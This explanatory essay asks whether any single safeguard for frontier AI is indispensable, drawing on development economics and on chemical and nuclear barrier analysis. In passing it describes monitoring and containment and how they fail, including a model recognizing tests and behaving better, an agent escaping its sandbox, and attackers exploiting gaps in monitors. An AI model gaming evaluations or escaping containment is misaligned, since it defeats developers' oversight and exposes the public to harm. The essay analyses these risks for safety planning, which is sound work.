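# Does frontier AI safety depend on any one indispensable safeguard, or can safeguards replace one another?

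## What it means for a safeguard to be indispensable

Frontier AI safety is the effort to keep the most capable general-purpose AI systems from causing severe harm. Most of these systems are large language models or agents, which are programs developers build from such models to take actions like writing and running code or using the web. People may misuse a system to attack computer networks or make a biological weapon, and a system may also do damage that nobody asked for. A safeguard is any measure meant to lower the chance or the size of harm from an AI system. Frontier companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, use several.

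Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sort technical safeguards by the stage at which they act. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts them in its series *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* by what they do. Put the two lists together, add the security controls that developers promise in their own safety policies, and six main kinds emerge:

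- Alignment training acts on the model itself. Developers train it to pursue what they intend, mostly with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and training makes the well-rated kind more likely.
- Evaluation acts between training and release, and again afterwards. Testers measure what the model can do and how it behaves.
- Monitoring acts while the model runs. Software or people check requests, answers, written reasoning or internal computations for signs of trouble, and step in if they find any.
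- Containment also acts while the model runs, but on its surroundings. A sandbox, which is a closed computing environment, cuts an agent off from the internet or from files it does not need.
- Security of the model's weights acts from training onward. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever copies them has the model.
- Restraint can act at any point. A developer declines to train a system, pauses, delays a release or admits only some users.

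Evaluation differs from the other safeguards because a test result changes nothing by itself. In the process the Frontier Model Forum describes, developers first assess whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and they apply the other safeguards only if it has.

### Layers of protection

Developers layer these measures so that several safeguards stand on one harm path (a sequence of events by which a system could cause a given harm) and the failure of one is not enough to cause harm. Engineers call this defense in depth. The usual picture comes from James Reason, who drew the barriers in a hazardous system as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a 2005 medical paper, the holes open and close at random, and harm gets through when they all line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) calculates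 that ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten will, if they fail independently, all fail together once in ten billion times, whereas a single safeguard ten times as reliable as any of them fails once in a hundred. Shared causes of failure shrink that advantage, possibly to nothing. People who adapt the picture to AI tend to leave out that each slice is a barrier against one particular hazard, as described in PSNet's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from a US patient-safety site. For example, the rule that the surgeon marks the site when first meeting the patient is a barrier against surgery on the wrong part of the body, but not against infection.

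### Necessary, sufficient, substitute, complement

The argument for layering safeguards is that no single one is sufficient. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states that "no single strategy should be treated as a comprehensive solution". There is good evidence for this. Bengio and colleagues cite an initiative that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, each of which made a model break its own developer's rules. But these attacks don't show whether any safeguard is indispensable, because one that is insufficient on its own could still be necessary or could be fully replaceable by others.

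*The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions* (Swartz, 1997) gives the standard definitions. A condition is necessary for a result if its absence guarantees the absence of the result, and sufficient if its presence guarantees the result. Air is necessary for human life but not sufficient. An uneventful flight from Calgary to Vancouver is sufficient for getting there but not necessary, since one could also drive or take the train. So even if no single safeguard is sufficient for safety, it doesn't follow that every safeguard is necessary.

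Safeguards are substitutes when more of one can make up for less of another. For example, the Frontier Model Forum observes that models with stronger behavioral alignment might need fewer access restrictions. Safeguards are complements when each is of little use without the others, as a test is of little use if nobody acts on the result. Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. The Forum advises developers not to use data filtering (removing dangerous material from a model's training data) on its own, partly because a user can supply the missing knowledge in a prompt. Filtering alone still helps, but less than filtering combined with a check on prompts.

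Two safeguards can partly replace each other even if both are indispensable. For example, a developer may be able to loosen some access restrictions if it improves training, but still find that no amount of training lets it drop the restrictions altogether.

### The test

A safeguard is indispensable if every feasible arrangement that keeps risk within a stated limit includes it. An arrangement is the whole set of safeguards that a developer applies to a system. In symbols, let *F* be the set of feasible arrangements, *R(a)* the risk under arrangement *a*, and *L* the limit. Safeguard *s* is indispensable if *s* belongs to every *a* in *F* for which *R(a)* ≤ *L*.

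A claim of indispensability is therefore harder to prove than to refute. A single arrangement that lacks the safeguard and still passes refutes the claim, but proving it requires ruling out every such arrangement, including those nobody has thought of yet. If no feasible arrangement meets the limit, every safeguard trivially satisfies the condition, even a useless one, so the test is informative only if at least one arrangement passes.

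Whether a safeguard is indispensable depends on the details of the case, as a made-up example shows. A company runs a coding agent on its own servers. With no safeguards, the agent has a 1 in 10 chance of breaking into some outside system within a year, and the company will accept a chance of 1 in 1,000. Alignment training, monitoring and containment each cut the chance tenfold. The example assumes that the safeguards fail independently, so these reductions multiply. Each row of the table after the first changes one thing about this case.

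| What changes | Arrangements that meet the limit | Indispensable |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any two of the three, or all three | None |
| The limit: 1 in 10,000 | All three together | All three |
| The system's capability: a stronger agent often gets out of its sandbox, so containment only halves the chance | Training with monitoring, with or without containment | Training and monitoring |
| What is feasible: the agent's work requires the open internet, so containment is out | Training with monitoring | Training and monitoring |
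| The harm path: an outsider steals the weights and uses the model for attacks | Any that includes strong security of the weights | Security of the weights |

In the last row, a thief runs the stolen model on other machines, out of reach of the company's monitors and sandbox. Alignment training travels with the weights, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that further training on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens of them, can rapidly undo it. The company therefore has to rely on security to prevent the theft.

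Containment is dispensable in the first and third rows but indispensable in the second. The question "Is containment indispensable?" therefore has no answer until someone has filled in four blanks. The second column of such a table would be hard to write for any real system because *L* is usually missing. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers' safety frameworks typically set no explicit numerical risk limits, unlike in aviation or nuclear power. Some disputes over whether a safeguard is indispensable are probably disputes over how much risk is acceptable, in which neither side gives a figure.

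Real developers also face many harm paths at once. If an arrangement has to meet the limit on every path, a safeguard that is indispensable on one path is indispensable overall. This favors people who say some safeguard is essential, because they need to find only one path on which nothing else works, while their opponents need an arrangement that meets the limit on every path.

### Not building the system

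The table leaves out the option of never running the agent. This option meets every limit in the table without any other safeguard. Under a literal reading of the test, then, no other safeguard is ever indispensable as long as the company can feasibly choose not to run the agent. That conclusion is correct, but it is of no use to a developer who intends to build the system.

One reply is that abstaining is not feasible. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for whatever a developer gives up in order to be safe, and their example of a tax that is too high is building only AI as capable as that of 2010. Such systems could not cause a catastrophe, but the benefits of more capable AI are so large that many actors would build it anyway. This is a claim about the whole field. A single company can abstain, but doing so does not remove the risk from its competitors' systems. Whether abstaining is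 feasible therefore depends on whose choice is under discussion, and people who argue about it often have different actors in mind.

It is cleaner to ask which safeguards a system of a stated capability needs, given that someone builds and runs it. Full restraint is then the fallback when no combination of safeguards passes, rather than a safeguard itself. Developers have given it roughly that role in their policies. According to Bengio and colleagues' early 2026 summary of the frameworks, OpenAI committed to halt further development of a model in its "Critical" tier until safeguards and security reach the standard for that tier, and Meta committed to stop development at its own critical level. Milder restraint, such as a staged release or access for vetted users only, can be combined with monitoring and other safeguards, and the test treats it as one of them.

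### Measure, function and date

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* warns that both terms are systematically ambiguous. Calling a safeguard "necessary" can mean at least three things: that the particular measure is necessary, that the job it does is necessary, or that the measure is necessary only with current techniques.

Swartz gives an example of the difference between a measure and the job it does. A philosophy textbook listed good batteries among the necessary conditions for hearing music from a Walkman, a portable cassette player. But the player only needs a source of power, which a plug-in adapter can also provide. The sociologist Robert Merton made the same point about social institutions when he wrote that one function can be "diversely fulfilled by alternative items" (quoted in Elwell, *Merton on Structural Functionalism*).

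Chain-of-thought monitoring uses software to read the text that a model writes while it reasons and look for signs of bad intent. One possible substitute is linear probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The Frontier Model Forum thinks they may catch a problem even where the text looks harmless. Whether or not probes are good enough today, anyone who calls chain-of-thought monitoring necessary has to explain why neither they nor anything else could do its job. The claim that some form of detection is necessary is harder to refute, because replacing one detector with another still relies on detection. In the discussion under *Six thoughts on AI safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, one participant argues that some amount of detection would always be necessary, particularly in a world where most AI systems are aligned and a small fraction are not.

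The vaguer a function is, the easier it is to defend the claim that it is indispensable. "Something must keep the agent from doing harm" is true but too vague to be useful. A fair test of such a claim is whether we can describe an arrangement that lacks the function and might still be safe enough. A sandbox with no detection might be one, if it is so tight that misbehavior inside it has no effect outside it. The participant's claim about detection therefore has content and could be false.

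*Adapting Cybersecurity Frameworks to Manage Frontier AI Risks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes three ways to look for gaps in a developer's protections: by function, by stage of the model's life, and by the techniques attackers use. The institute recommends starting with functions. A developer who checks by stage can find safeguards at every stage and still lack one that performs an essential function.

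The dated claim is the easiest to mistake for one of the others because writers usually leave out the date. Testing looks unavoidable at present partly because the alternative, mathematically proving that a model is safe, does not yet scale to large models, as Bengio and colleagues report. If such proofs did scale and covered the conditions of real use, some testing might become redundant. A safeguard can also become indispensable over time. Among the general failure modes Dung and Mai list is that a technique may provide safety only up to some level of capability. If that happens, a safeguard that developers can skip today may become necessary next year.

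### Three positions

With the terms fixed, the positions in the dispute are short to state.

- No safeguard is indispensable: for each one, some feasible arrangement without it meets the limit.
- One safeguard is indispensable: every arrangement that meets the limit contains it, whatever else varies.
- Several safeguards are each indispensable: none of them can make up for the absence of another.

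The claim that no safeguard is indispensable means only that a developer can drop any one safeguard if it has the right replacements, not that it can drop them all. In the first row of the table, the company can do without any one of its three safeguards, but not without two at once. Each position is true in some row of the table, so two people who defend different positions with different rows in mind are not yet disagreeing.

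## The case for substitutes from economic development

Economists in the 1950s and 1960s debated a similar question, whether a poor country must have certain things in place before it can industrialize. Walt Rostow, an American economic historian, made the best-known case that it must. In *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), he argued that every economy passes through the same five stages and must meet the "preconditions for take-off" in the second. It needed more productive farms, railways and other public works, an effective national government, and people willing to put money into modern industry. Investment could then rise from around 5 percent of national income to more than 10 percent, which for Rostow marked the take-off into lasting growth. He allowed some variation in how countries met the preconditions, but left them much less room to skip any.

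In Rostow's view, a country that lacks one of the prerequisites has to acquire it before its economy can take off. The claim that several safeguards are each indispensable follows the same logic. Rostow's critics replied that the first country to industrialize happened to have these prerequisites, and that later countries industrialized with substitutes.

### What Germany and Russia used instead

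The main critic was Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian at Harvard. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (Gerschenkron, 1962), he began from Marx's remark that the more industrial country shows the less industrial one its own future. Gerschenkron thought this was half true. Germany broadly followed England's earlier path, but a latecomer's development can differ fundamentally from its forerunner's because the country is late.

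According to *Gerschenkron's Model of Industrialization in the Context of Economic Backwardness* (St John, 2021), Gerschenkron called an economy "backward" if it industrialized after Britain because it lacked one or more prerequisites, such as capital, wage labor or entrepreneurs. In an essay of the 1950s, *Reflections on the Concept of “Prerequisites” of Modern Industrialization* (Gerschenkron, reprinted 1994), he argued that countries had found substitutes for the prerequisites they lacked and that poor countries of his own day could do so too.

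He ranked the countries of Europe by how far behind they started. The further behind a country was, the larger and more centralized the institution that made up for the gap.

| Country | Starting position | What first supplied capital and direction | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Advanced | Industry's own earnings, guided by the market | No change of source |
| Germany | Moderately backward | Large banks | Industry outgrew the banks |
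| Russia | Very backward | The state | Banks, and then independent industry |

The German banks collected savings, lent them to industrial firms and helped manage those firms. They provided the capital and management that private fortunes and experienced entrepreneurs had provided in England.

Russia was further behind and so needed more substitutes. Peasants were too poor to buy many factory goods, so in the 1890s the government created demand for heavy industry by building railways. Private savings were small, so the state raised money itself. Skilled labor and home-grown technology were scarce, so firms imported advanced machinery and put it in large plants. After the revolution of 1905, in Gerschenkron's account, banks took over the leading role from the government. By then Russia had enough of what it had lacked to continue industrializing roughly as Germany had.

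These substitutes were expensive. In *Alexander Gerschenkron*, a review essay on Gerschenkron's 1962 book, Fishlow (2003) lists among the book's main hypotheses that more backward countries needed more coercive and comprehensive measures to hold down consumption and force saving. Gerschenkron held that Russian peasants paid through taxes so heavy that they gave up grain for export while they went hungry. The economic historian John Munro finds that charge dubious and points out that the state also borrowed heavily, especially abroad. How much the substitutes cost and who paid for them are therefore in dispute. The more general claim, that costs rise with how much a country has to replace, does not depend on the Russian taxes alone.

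Gerschenkron's history is strong evidence that particular institutions are replaceable, but hardly any evidence that their functions are. Germany and Russia industrialized without English-style private fortunes, but they still needed capital. Whether they lacked a prerequisite therefore depends on how we describe it. Germany shows that "a class of wealthy private investors" isn't required, but all three countries had "some way of getting savings into factories".

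Some later economists kept a modest version of the old view for roughly these reasons. *The concept of preconditions for industrialization*, a paper on nineteenth-century Brazil, accepts that Gerschenkron showed that the preconditions are not rigid, but maintains that it is still worth identifying those a country must approximately fulfill.

### Obstacles that vanish

Albert Hirschman, a German-born economist, went to Colombia in 1952 to advise its planning council and came to distrust comprehensive plans. Other economists of the day held that a country had to expand many industries together because each needed the others as customers (the "big push" is one form of this view). Hirschman objected that this left development unexplained, since it couldn't account for how a poor economy ever gets started. He started from scarce capital and poor markets and asked how investment could happen anyway.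 According to Alacevich (2021), in *In praise of possibility*, he was interested in how development can advance "in the absence of apparently indispensable prerequisites". Alacevich (2016), in *Albert O. Hirschman*, traces part of Hirschman's method to Gerschenkron, a colleague for a time.

Hirschman turned this into a classification in his 1965 paper, *Obstacles to Development: A Classification and a Quasi-Vanishing Act*. A missing prerequisite is an obstacle, and he sorted alleged obstacles by what they turn out to be on closer inspection. The examples here come from his other work and from Gerschenkron's.

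- The obstacle turns out to be an asset. Latin American governments often passed sweeping reform laws and then failed to enforce them, which looked like plain dysfunction. Hirschman noticed that the laws stayed on the books, where a later government could pick them up and enforce them.
- Removing it turns out to be unnecessary. Germany did not have to wait for private fortunes on the English scale, because its banks offered a way around the shortage.
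- Removing it can wait. One might think that a country needs a new legal order, perhaps a revolution, before it can redistribute land. In Colombia peasants first seized uncultivated land illegally, and a reformist government made the result legal afterwards.

The "quasi" in the title matters because some obstacles don't vanish, and Hirschman admitted that it is hard to tell beforehand which ones will. His essay on why people fail to notice change, *Liderazgo, percepción del cambio y subdesarrollo*, describes how he landed in Bogotá after five years away and saw passengers cover their noses with handkerchiefs against the outside air, as they always had. His first thought was that nothing had changed. The habit is harmless, and a country can keep it at any level of wealth, but a visitor who first saw it when the country was poor takes it for part of the poverty. While a country is still backward,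 he writes, it is hard to predict which traits have to change and which can safely stay.

The German banks replaced something that served a purpose. Colombia didn't need to replace the habit of covering one's nose with a handkerchief, because the habit had never held the country back. Similarly, when a developer drops a safeguard and nothing bad happens, it may have found a substitute, or the safeguard may never have done much. Only the first case is evidence that safeguards can replace one another.

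Hirschman made his most optimistic argument in *The Principle of the Hiding Hand* (1967), which says that planners underestimate both a project's difficulties and their own ability to solve them, and that the two errors often offset each other. When some irrigation projects turned out to have too little water, the people running them found sources that no one had counted on. The San Lorenzo project in northern Peru suffered long delays while officials rethought what kind of farming it should serve. This led to a pilot scheme for small family farms, with credit and training for people who had owned no land. Hirschman granted that one can't expect a substitute to turn up every time.

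### One function, several institutions

Dani Rodrik, an economist at Harvard, restated the argument for modern policy, most fully in *One Economics, Many Recipes* (2007). He accepts that for an economy to grow, investors need some assurance that they will keep their returns, producers need incentives to produce more, and money has to hold its value reasonably well. But he denies that only one set of institutions can meet these requirements.

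His favorite example is China after 1978. Standard advice to a planned economy was to free prices and privatize land, but China kept the plan and added a market to it. Farmers still had to deliver a fixed quota of grain to the state at a low official price, but they could sell anything beyond that at market prices. A farmer therefore had the same incentive to grow one more sack as he would have had in a fully free market, and China created that incentive without the institution economists usually associate with it. The state still got its cheap grain for the cities, so the groups that benefited from the old system had less reason to resist.

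The function here, "an incentive to produce the next unit," is specific enough that we can check whether an arrangement provides it before we know how fast the economy will grow. The reverse also happens when a government copies an institution's form but gets none of its function.

Woolcock (2019), in *Why Does Hirschmanian Development Remain Mired on the Margins*, goes further than Rodrik. He argues that institutional reform has as many solutions as there are cases of the problem, although one can still identify general principles. Reformers can therefore copy little from elsewhere and have to work out much of the solution locally.

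### Finding the constraint that binds

*Growth Diagnostics*, a 2005 paper by Ricardo Hausmann, Rodrik and Andrés Velasco, proposes an alternative to giving governments a full list of prerequisites. Its method is to find the one constraint that holds growth back most at the moment, which it calls the binding constraint.

The method works like a medical diagnosis, inferring causes from symptoms. Suppose private investment is low, either because investors expect poor returns or because they can't get affordable finance. If finance is the problem, interest rates are high and firms invest more as soon as money becomes available. If returns are the problem, banks have money to lend but few borrowers. If the symptoms point to low returns, the analyst then asks whether the country lacks complementary things such as roads and skills, or whether investors fear losing their profits to taxes, corruption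 or instability.

The paper compares two slow-growing economies, Brazil and El Salvador. Brazil had plenty of promising investments but very high interest rates, so its binding constraint was finance. El Salvador had carried out many of the standard reforms and could borrow fairly cheaply, but its firms saw little worth investing in. A program to improve banking would have helped Brazil but done little for El Salvador. According to a column in Project Syndicate, governments should work on the immediate binding constraint and then move on to the next, instead of trying to fix everything at once.

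The other constraints still matter, because when a government relaxes one, another begins to bind. The method sets the order in which to address them, and a country may eventually have to address most of them.

### The argument for AI safety, premise by premise

The following argument by analogy is based on these economists' work, but they did not make it themselves. Its strongest form has four premises.

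1. People call a safeguard indispensable largely because the developers who have avoided disaster so far all use it.
2. Safety requires the job that a safeguard does, and more than one measure can do that job.
3. For every safeguard, some feasible measure or combination of measures can take over its job.
4. The replacement works well enough to keep risk within the limit, at a cost the developer can bear.

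It follows that no safeguard is indispensable.

The first premise parallels Gerschenkron's complaint about England. It is fair, because a handful of companies that copy each other's methods are a poor sample of what is possible. But it removes only one bad reason for believing a safeguard is indispensable. The case for securing a model's weights, for instance, doesn't depend on what other companies do, because the monitors can't reach a stolen copy.

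Economic history supports the second premise best. But someone who accepts it can still hold that detection, for example, is indispensable in some form, just as every industrial country needed capital in some form.

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise, which covers every case, while the history provides only some. Private fortunes, free grain prices and a prior revolution all proved replaceable somewhere. We can reasonably conclude from these examples that people are too quick to call things necessary, but not that nothing is necessary, and Hirschman didn't claim that. The premise has to be argued one safeguard at a time, by identifying an actual replacement for each.

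Hirschman's classes are useful for thinking about AI safeguards. A current limitation of language models may be an asset, because if a model can't solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning, monitors can read that reasoning. A developer can also postpone some safeguards, as companies already do when they apply the strictest measures only after a model crosses a capability threshold. Postponing a safeguard is weaker than replacing it, because the developer must still add it later and needs a reliable way to tell when it has become necessary.

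Gerschenkron's point about the burdens of substitution applies to the fourth premise. A company that can't trust its alignment training might compensate with a tighter sandbox and closer monitoring. Its agents would be able to do less, and its staff or software would read more of its customers' work. At some point the company would do better to fix the training. If Gerschenkron was right about the taxes, the people who went hungry because of Russia's substitute had not chosen it. A developer may likewise choose a cheaper safeguard and leave the public with the extra risk.

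Growth diagnostics carries over to AI safety less well than it first appears. Suppose a company faces three risks of harm each year: a 1 in 100 chance through theft of the model's weights, 1 in 1,000 through an agent breaking into an outside system, and 1 in 2,000 through misuse by customers. The company will accept a total of 1 in 1,000. Theft is the largest risk, and better security that cuts it tenfold removes most of the total. The three chances still add up to about 1 in 400, which is two and a half times the limit. A government that has fixed its binding constraint can benefit from the growth while it looks for the next one, but the company can't run the system within its limit until it reduces the risk further.

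### Where the analogy is weak

Gerschenkron's substitutes are evidence about latecomers such as Germany and Russia, but the leading AI developers are in the position of England, which industrialized first. Latecomers could borrow machinery, skilled people and technical knowledge from countries that had already industrialized. They could do without England's prerequisites partly because England had had them. A smaller AI company may similarly get by with safety methods and tools that larger ones developed. The history of latecomers is little evidence about whether the first company to build a new kind of system can do without such methods and tools.

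It is also uncertain how much investment banks, the best-known substitute, contributed to German industrialization. In lecture notes for the University of Toronto, Munro agrees that they financed industry on a larger absolute scale in Germany than anywhere else, but warns that it may be misleading to treat them as a prime cause of industrialization there. If the banks mostly followed growth that had other causes, Germany may have had more of the ordinary prerequisites than Gerschenkron thought. AI developers face the same problem. If a company replaces one safeguard with another and then has a year without a serious incident, it doesn't yet know that the new safeguard was the reason.

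A related difficulty is that historians can always find a substitute after the fact. Any country that industrialized without a supposed prerequisite will have had something else, perhaps a strong state or an unusual banking system, that they can name as the substitute. If the country had stagnated, the same feature would have attracted no notice. Fishlow makes a version of this criticism when he observes that Gerschenkron treated Austria as a failed case but gave failure no central place in his theory.

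One can fix this by saying in advance where a substitute should appear. Good (1973), in *Backwardness and the Role of Banking*, tried this for banks. He grouped eight European countries, from England to Russia, by how backward they had been, and compared how important banks were during each country's growth spurt. A theory that predicts banks in the middle group, and the state first in the most backward one, can be proved wrong. Gerschenkron's approach has proved durable. Good later judged in *Austria-Hungary* that much of the research it inspired was highly critical, but that no alternative had replaced it.

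Successes alone can refute a claim of necessity, because one country that succeeded without a supposed prerequisite is a counterexample, however many others failed. But an AI developer deciding whether to drop a safeguard needs to know how often dropping it has led to failure, and successes alone can't show that. Woolcock cites a 2015 study by Bent Flyvbjerg and Cass Sunstein that counted failures too. It used more than 300 large projects to test Hirschman's idea that unforeseen problems prompt unforeseen solutions, and found the harmful outcome 2.5 times as likely as the good one. Woolcock doesn't think this settles much about Hirschman's wider approach, but it gives developers little reason to expect that a replacement safeguard will turn up when they need one.

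Countries could accept such odds because they could try again. Suppose each attempt at industrialization has a 1 in 5 chance of success and attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 89 percent. Now suppose a company's safeguards give each new system a 9 in 10 chance of avoiding catastrophe. The chance that ten systems in a row avoid it is only about 35 percent, despite the better odds for each one, because safety requires every attempt to succeed, while growth requires only one success. People may not get another try after a large enough catastrophe. The comparison with growth is much more apt for smaller harms, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, where developers can learn from experience which safeguards can replace others.

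Finally, an attacker who wants a model's weights, or a model that is trying to get out of its sandbox, gains directly from finding the one case that a substitute safeguard doesn't cover. No one looks for a country's missing institution in order to bring down its economy. Some people do exploit economies. Fishlow faults Gerschenkron for paying too little attention to the classes and interests that try to control an interventionist state, and Woolcock attributes many of the failed projects to people who preyed on budgets and contracts. But such people want a share of the money, and most of them would rather the economy kept producing it. A bank that finances most good factories is an adequate substitute for private investors even though it misses a few. But a monitor that catches most attacks may be a bad substitute for containment if it misses one recognizable kind, because attackers who learn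 of the gap will use that kind.

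## The case for substitutes from safety engineering

Gerschenkron could identify what Germany used in place of private fortunes only in hindsight, and he had no way to calculate beforehand whether it would be enough. Engineers who design chemical plants and nuclear reactors have to do that calculation before operation begins. Their methods are probably the strongest support for the view that safeguards can replace one another, because engineers use them to specify how good a replacement has to be.

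### Swapping barriers in a chemical plant

Chemical companies use a method called layers of protection analysis to decide whether a hazard has enough barriers. For one harm path, the analyst estimates how many times a year the event that starts it (the initiating event) occurs. The analyst then estimates each barrier's probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it doesn't work when needed. Multiplying the frequency by these probabilities gives the expected frequency of the harm, which the company compares with its limit.

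Take a made-up tank of flammable liquid. The device that controls its level breaks about once in ten years (0.1 times a year), and the pump then keeps running until the tank overflows. The company will accept liquid escaping from the site at most 0.00001 times a year, or once in 100,000 years. It has three barriers:

- An alarm sounds and an operator stops the pump. This fails 1 time in 10.
- An automatic trip closes the valve that feeds the tank. This fails 1 time in 100.
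- A wall around the tank holds the spilled liquid. This fails 1 time in 10.

The expected frequency is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001 a year, which just meets the limit.

The trip is the best of these barriers, but two weaker ones could replace it. Suppose the company instead installs two cheaper trips, one that closes the valve and one that cuts power to the pump, each of which fails 1 time in 10. If they fail independently, both fail 1 time in 100, as often as the trip they replace. The calculation becomes 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, and the answer is still 0.00001.

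The limit is 10,000 times lower than the frequency of the initiating event, so the barriers together must reduce that frequency by four factors of ten. The alarm and the wall supply one each, together matching the two supplied by the original trip. Any set of barriers that adds up to at least four meets the limit. A barrier is indispensable on this path only if everything else the company could feasibly install adds up to less than four.

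The method doesn't let a company count whatever it likes, though. A barrier earns credit only if it meets three conditions:

- It is effective, meaning that it can stop this particular event by itself. An alarm that sounds two minutes before the tank overflows doesn't count if the operator needs ten minutes to reach the pump.
- It is independent of the initiating event and of the other barriers. An alarm that reads the same gauge as the broken controller may never sound.
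- It is auditable, so that the company can show from tests and records that the barrier works as often as claimed.

The numbers depend on the last condition. Suppose the original trip develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average, or 0.02 times a year, and technicians test it every year and repair any fault they find. A fault then lasts half a year on average before they find it, so the chance that the trip is faulty at any moment is about 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. If they tested it only every ten years, the chance would be about 0.02 × 5 = 0.1. The same trip therefore reduces the risk by a factor of about 100 with annual tests but only about 10 with tests every ten years, so the company can also test more often instead of adding a second trip.

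AI developers have the most trouble meeting this condition. A valve fails at much the same rate whether or not anyone is testing it, but a model may recognize a test and behave better during it. Attackers also change their methods, so a monitor that caught 99 of last year's 100 attacks can't be assumed to cut the number of successful attacks a hundredfold this year.

A substitution also holds only for the accident path the analyst studied. If a company replaced the wall with a third trip, the analysis of overfilling would give the same result, but nothing would hold the liquid if the tank rusted through.

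### How much rests on one barrier

Nuclear risk analysts use a ratio called risk achievement worth to measure how heavily a plant relies on a single barrier. The ratio is *R₋ᵢ* / *R*, where *R₋ᵢ* is the risk when barrier *i* has failed for certain and *R* is the normal risk.

With the original trip out of action, liquid escapes from the made-up site 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 times a year, which is 100 times the normal rate of 0.00001. The same calculation gives the other values.

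| Barrier | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm and operator | 10 | 10 |
| Original trip | 100 | Removed |
| Cheaper trip on the valve | Not installed | 10 |
| Cheaper trip on the pump | Not installed | 10 |
| Wall | 10 | 10 |

The swap doesn't change the total risk but spreads it more evenly. One broken trip could previously make an escape a hundred times as likely, but now no single failure makes it more than ten times as likely.

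The measure holds everything else in the plant fixed, so a high value doesn't prove that a barrier is indispensable. Testing that requires letting the rest of the plant change. The original trip scored 100, and the company replaced it with two cheap parts. A barrier that scores 10 could be impossible to replace if the company has nothing left to install.

A low value doesn't mean the company can spare the barrier either. After the swap, the site is still exactly at its limit, so the failure of any one barrier takes it to ten times the limit. Suppose the company adds another barrier that fails 1 time in 10, which lowers the normal frequency to 0.000001. Every barrier still has a value of 10, but the site now meets its limit even if one of them fails, because its normal risk is a tenth of the limit. If a developer wants no safeguard to be necessary in its own arrangement, it needs at least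 one more than it takes to meet the limit.

The value also depends on the site's other risks. If an unrelated fault there released liquid 0.001 times a year, the original trip would score only about 2, because its failure would double a risk that was already far too high. Likewise, at an AI company with many unguarded ways for things to go wrong, no single safeguard would seem to matter much.

### When US regulators stopped requiring a containment building

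For most of the history of US nuclear power, the massive containment building around the reactor seemed indispensable. Most US plants are light-water reactors, which cool their fuel with ordinary water. *Functional Containment Performance Criteria for Non-Light-Water-Reactors* (Doane, 2018), a paper from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff to its commissioners, lists three barriers that keep radioactive material inside such a plant: the metal cladding on the fuel, the vessel and pipes that hold the water, and the containment building. The building is designed for one kind of accident, in which a large pipe breaks and very hot water escapes at high pressure. It has to withstand that pressure as well as hold in the radioactive material.

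Other reactors use different coolants and fuels. A high-temperature gas-cooled reactor uses helium, and its fuel consists of small particles, each sealed in its own coatings. Designers argued that the coatings could provide much of the containment that the building would otherwise provide. The staff called this "functional containment", which Doane defines as "a barrier, or a set of barriers taken together" that effectively limits how much radioactive material gets out.

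The idea of functional containment is older than the term. NRC's *Functional Containment Performance Criteria Background* quotes a 1965 Oak Ridge National Laboratory report that defined containment as whatever reliably achieves a specified reduction in the radioactivity that escapes, and noted that "leak-tight" structures do leak a little. Fort St. Vrain, a gas-cooled reactor that ran from 1979 to 1989, had a containment that vented pressure instead of holding it in. In 1993 the commissioners agreed that the staff could judge advanced designs by how well their containment performed. But in 2003, when the staff asked them to accept buildings that don't hold pressure as long as the plant met performance requirements, they refused, saying that they had too little information to decide and that the staff should work out the performance standards first.

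That took fifteen years. Under the method Doane put forward in 2018, a designer sorts possible events by expected frequency, and the more frequent an event is, the less harm it is allowed to do outside the plant. The designer then works out which parts of the plant hold back radioactive material in each event and sets a requirement for each part. If the building has to hold material back in some event, it becomes part of the functional containment and gets a requirement too. If other barriers are enough, the building may not have to be part of the functional containment. The commission's outside advisers supported the method but cautioned that setting criteria for individual parts is not easy.

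The commissioners agreed in December 2018. The question had been open for more than 25 years, according to *Key Commission Policy Issue Regarding Containment Now Resolved* (2018), a notice from GAIN, a US program that supports reactor developers.

Every design still has to limit radioactive releases, but the safeguard that looked indispensable turned out to be only one way to do so. Rodrik makes the same point about institutions, but the test is better here because a regulator can estimate the radiation dose at the edge of the site and compare it with a numerical limit. AI developers have no agreed equivalent of that dose.

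The swap also required a different reactor. Nobody proposed replacing a light-water plant's containment building with better fuel coatings. Even newer designs were treated differently at first. Guidance that the commission's staff issued in April 2018 let modular gas-cooled reactors use functional containment but still called for a pressure-retaining structure around sodium-cooled ones. The method that the commissioners approved that December was open to both. Similarly, a developer who wants to drop a sandbox may have to change the model, for instance by making it less capable, and not only add another safeguard around it.

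The building also had other jobs. The NRC background paper lists several that the structures around a reactor perform, directly or indirectly: protecting equipment from outside events, supporting it, shielding workers from radiation, helping remove heat, and keeping intruders out. Good fuel coatings do none of these. Similarly, a sandbox can both block an agent and record what it tried to do, so a developer who replaces only the blocking loses the record.

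In November 2026 the commission approved the construction of commercial gas-cooled reactors that have no containment building. The permit covers four reactors beside a Dow chemical plant in Texas (World Nuclear News, *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant*, 2026). A coating on each particle of fuel in effect serves as its containment, and the companies behind the project expect this to justify an emergency planning zone of 400 meters, compared with 16 kilometers for conventional reactors.

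Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, calls the approval reckless in *Approval of Construction of Four Containment-Free Reactors is Another Clear Sign* (2026). He objects that the design depends almost entirely on the fuel to hold in radioactive material, even in a severe accident, an ability that he says "has never been demonstrated". He also objects that the commission put off deciding whether the reactors need a physical containment.

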